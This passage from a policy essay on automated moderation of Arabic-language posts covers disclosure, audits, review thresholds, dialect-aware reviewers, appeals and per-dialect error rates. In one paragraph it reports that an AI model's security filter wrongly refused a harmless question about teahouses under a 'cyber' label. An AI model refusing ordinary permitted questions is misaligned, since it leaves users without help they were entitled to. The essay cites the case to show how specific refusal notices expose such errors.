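- Companies should disclose when and how they use it.
- They should audit it regularly for bias.
- Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and a person should decide promptly.
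- Companies should assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results.
- They should audit outside contractors.
- Lawmakers should not require automated moderation, directly or in effect.
- Policymakers should not dictate design choices to favor or disfavor particular speech.

The advice to lawmakers follows from the cost formula. A law that fines platforms for missed violations but not for wrongful removals makes misses more expensive for the company. If a company with a removal threshold of 80% now considers a miss twice as costly, it should lower the threshold to 67%, although the harm to users hasn't changed.

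Human review helps most where software makes the most mistakes. A perfect reviewer checking 170 removed posts a day, the pace of one TikTok moderator, would restore 17 harmless posts if 10% of removals were wrong, and 131 if 77% were. Reviewing posts before removal keeps harmless ones online without interruption, but also leaves real incitement up until a reviewer reaches it. A platform could reasonably remove the most dangerous material immediately and have a person review doubtful news reports or funeral notices before removing them.

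The reviewer also has to understand the post. Elswah recommends recruiting native annotators, and evidence that people judge sarcasm better in their own dialect supports this. Meta routes Arabic posts by dialect, which is a step in that direction, but it hasn't published the effect on errors. Specialist teams are harder to staff when a crisis multiplies the work in one dialect. Elswah counts at least six main contractors moderating content in the Arab world, so a company would have to check their hiring as well as its own, as EFF's advice on contractors implies.

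Telling users why they were blocked can expose an error that would otherwise look like a technical fault. The "cyber" label on Claude Fable 5's refusals showed researchers that a security filter had rejected a question about teahouses. Specific reasons may help people evade a rule, but that risk is small when users learn only which policy applied. Meta says it now gives more specific notices when it removes content after formal government reports. It reports no effect on appeals or on the number of corrected mistakes.

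Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest, but companies can use successful ones to find similar mistakes. After a user wins an appeal over a banked image, for instance, the company could restore every copy and remove the image from the bank.

EFF says that routes to a remedy in the region "have all but collapsed". Experience in Europe shows that people will use independent appeals as an alternative. According to Courthouse News, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 12,000 disputes eligible for review in the year to March 2026, and the monthly number grew ninefold. Those figures measure demand rather than accuracy, and the service is only for users in the EU.

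Published error rates would let outsiders see whether any of these measures work. But a company could improve its worldwide precision by enforcing fewer rules or fixing spam removals, without moderating Arabic political posts any more accurately. It should therefore publish false-positive and miss rates for each major variety of Arabic, measured on the same kinds of posts before and after a change.
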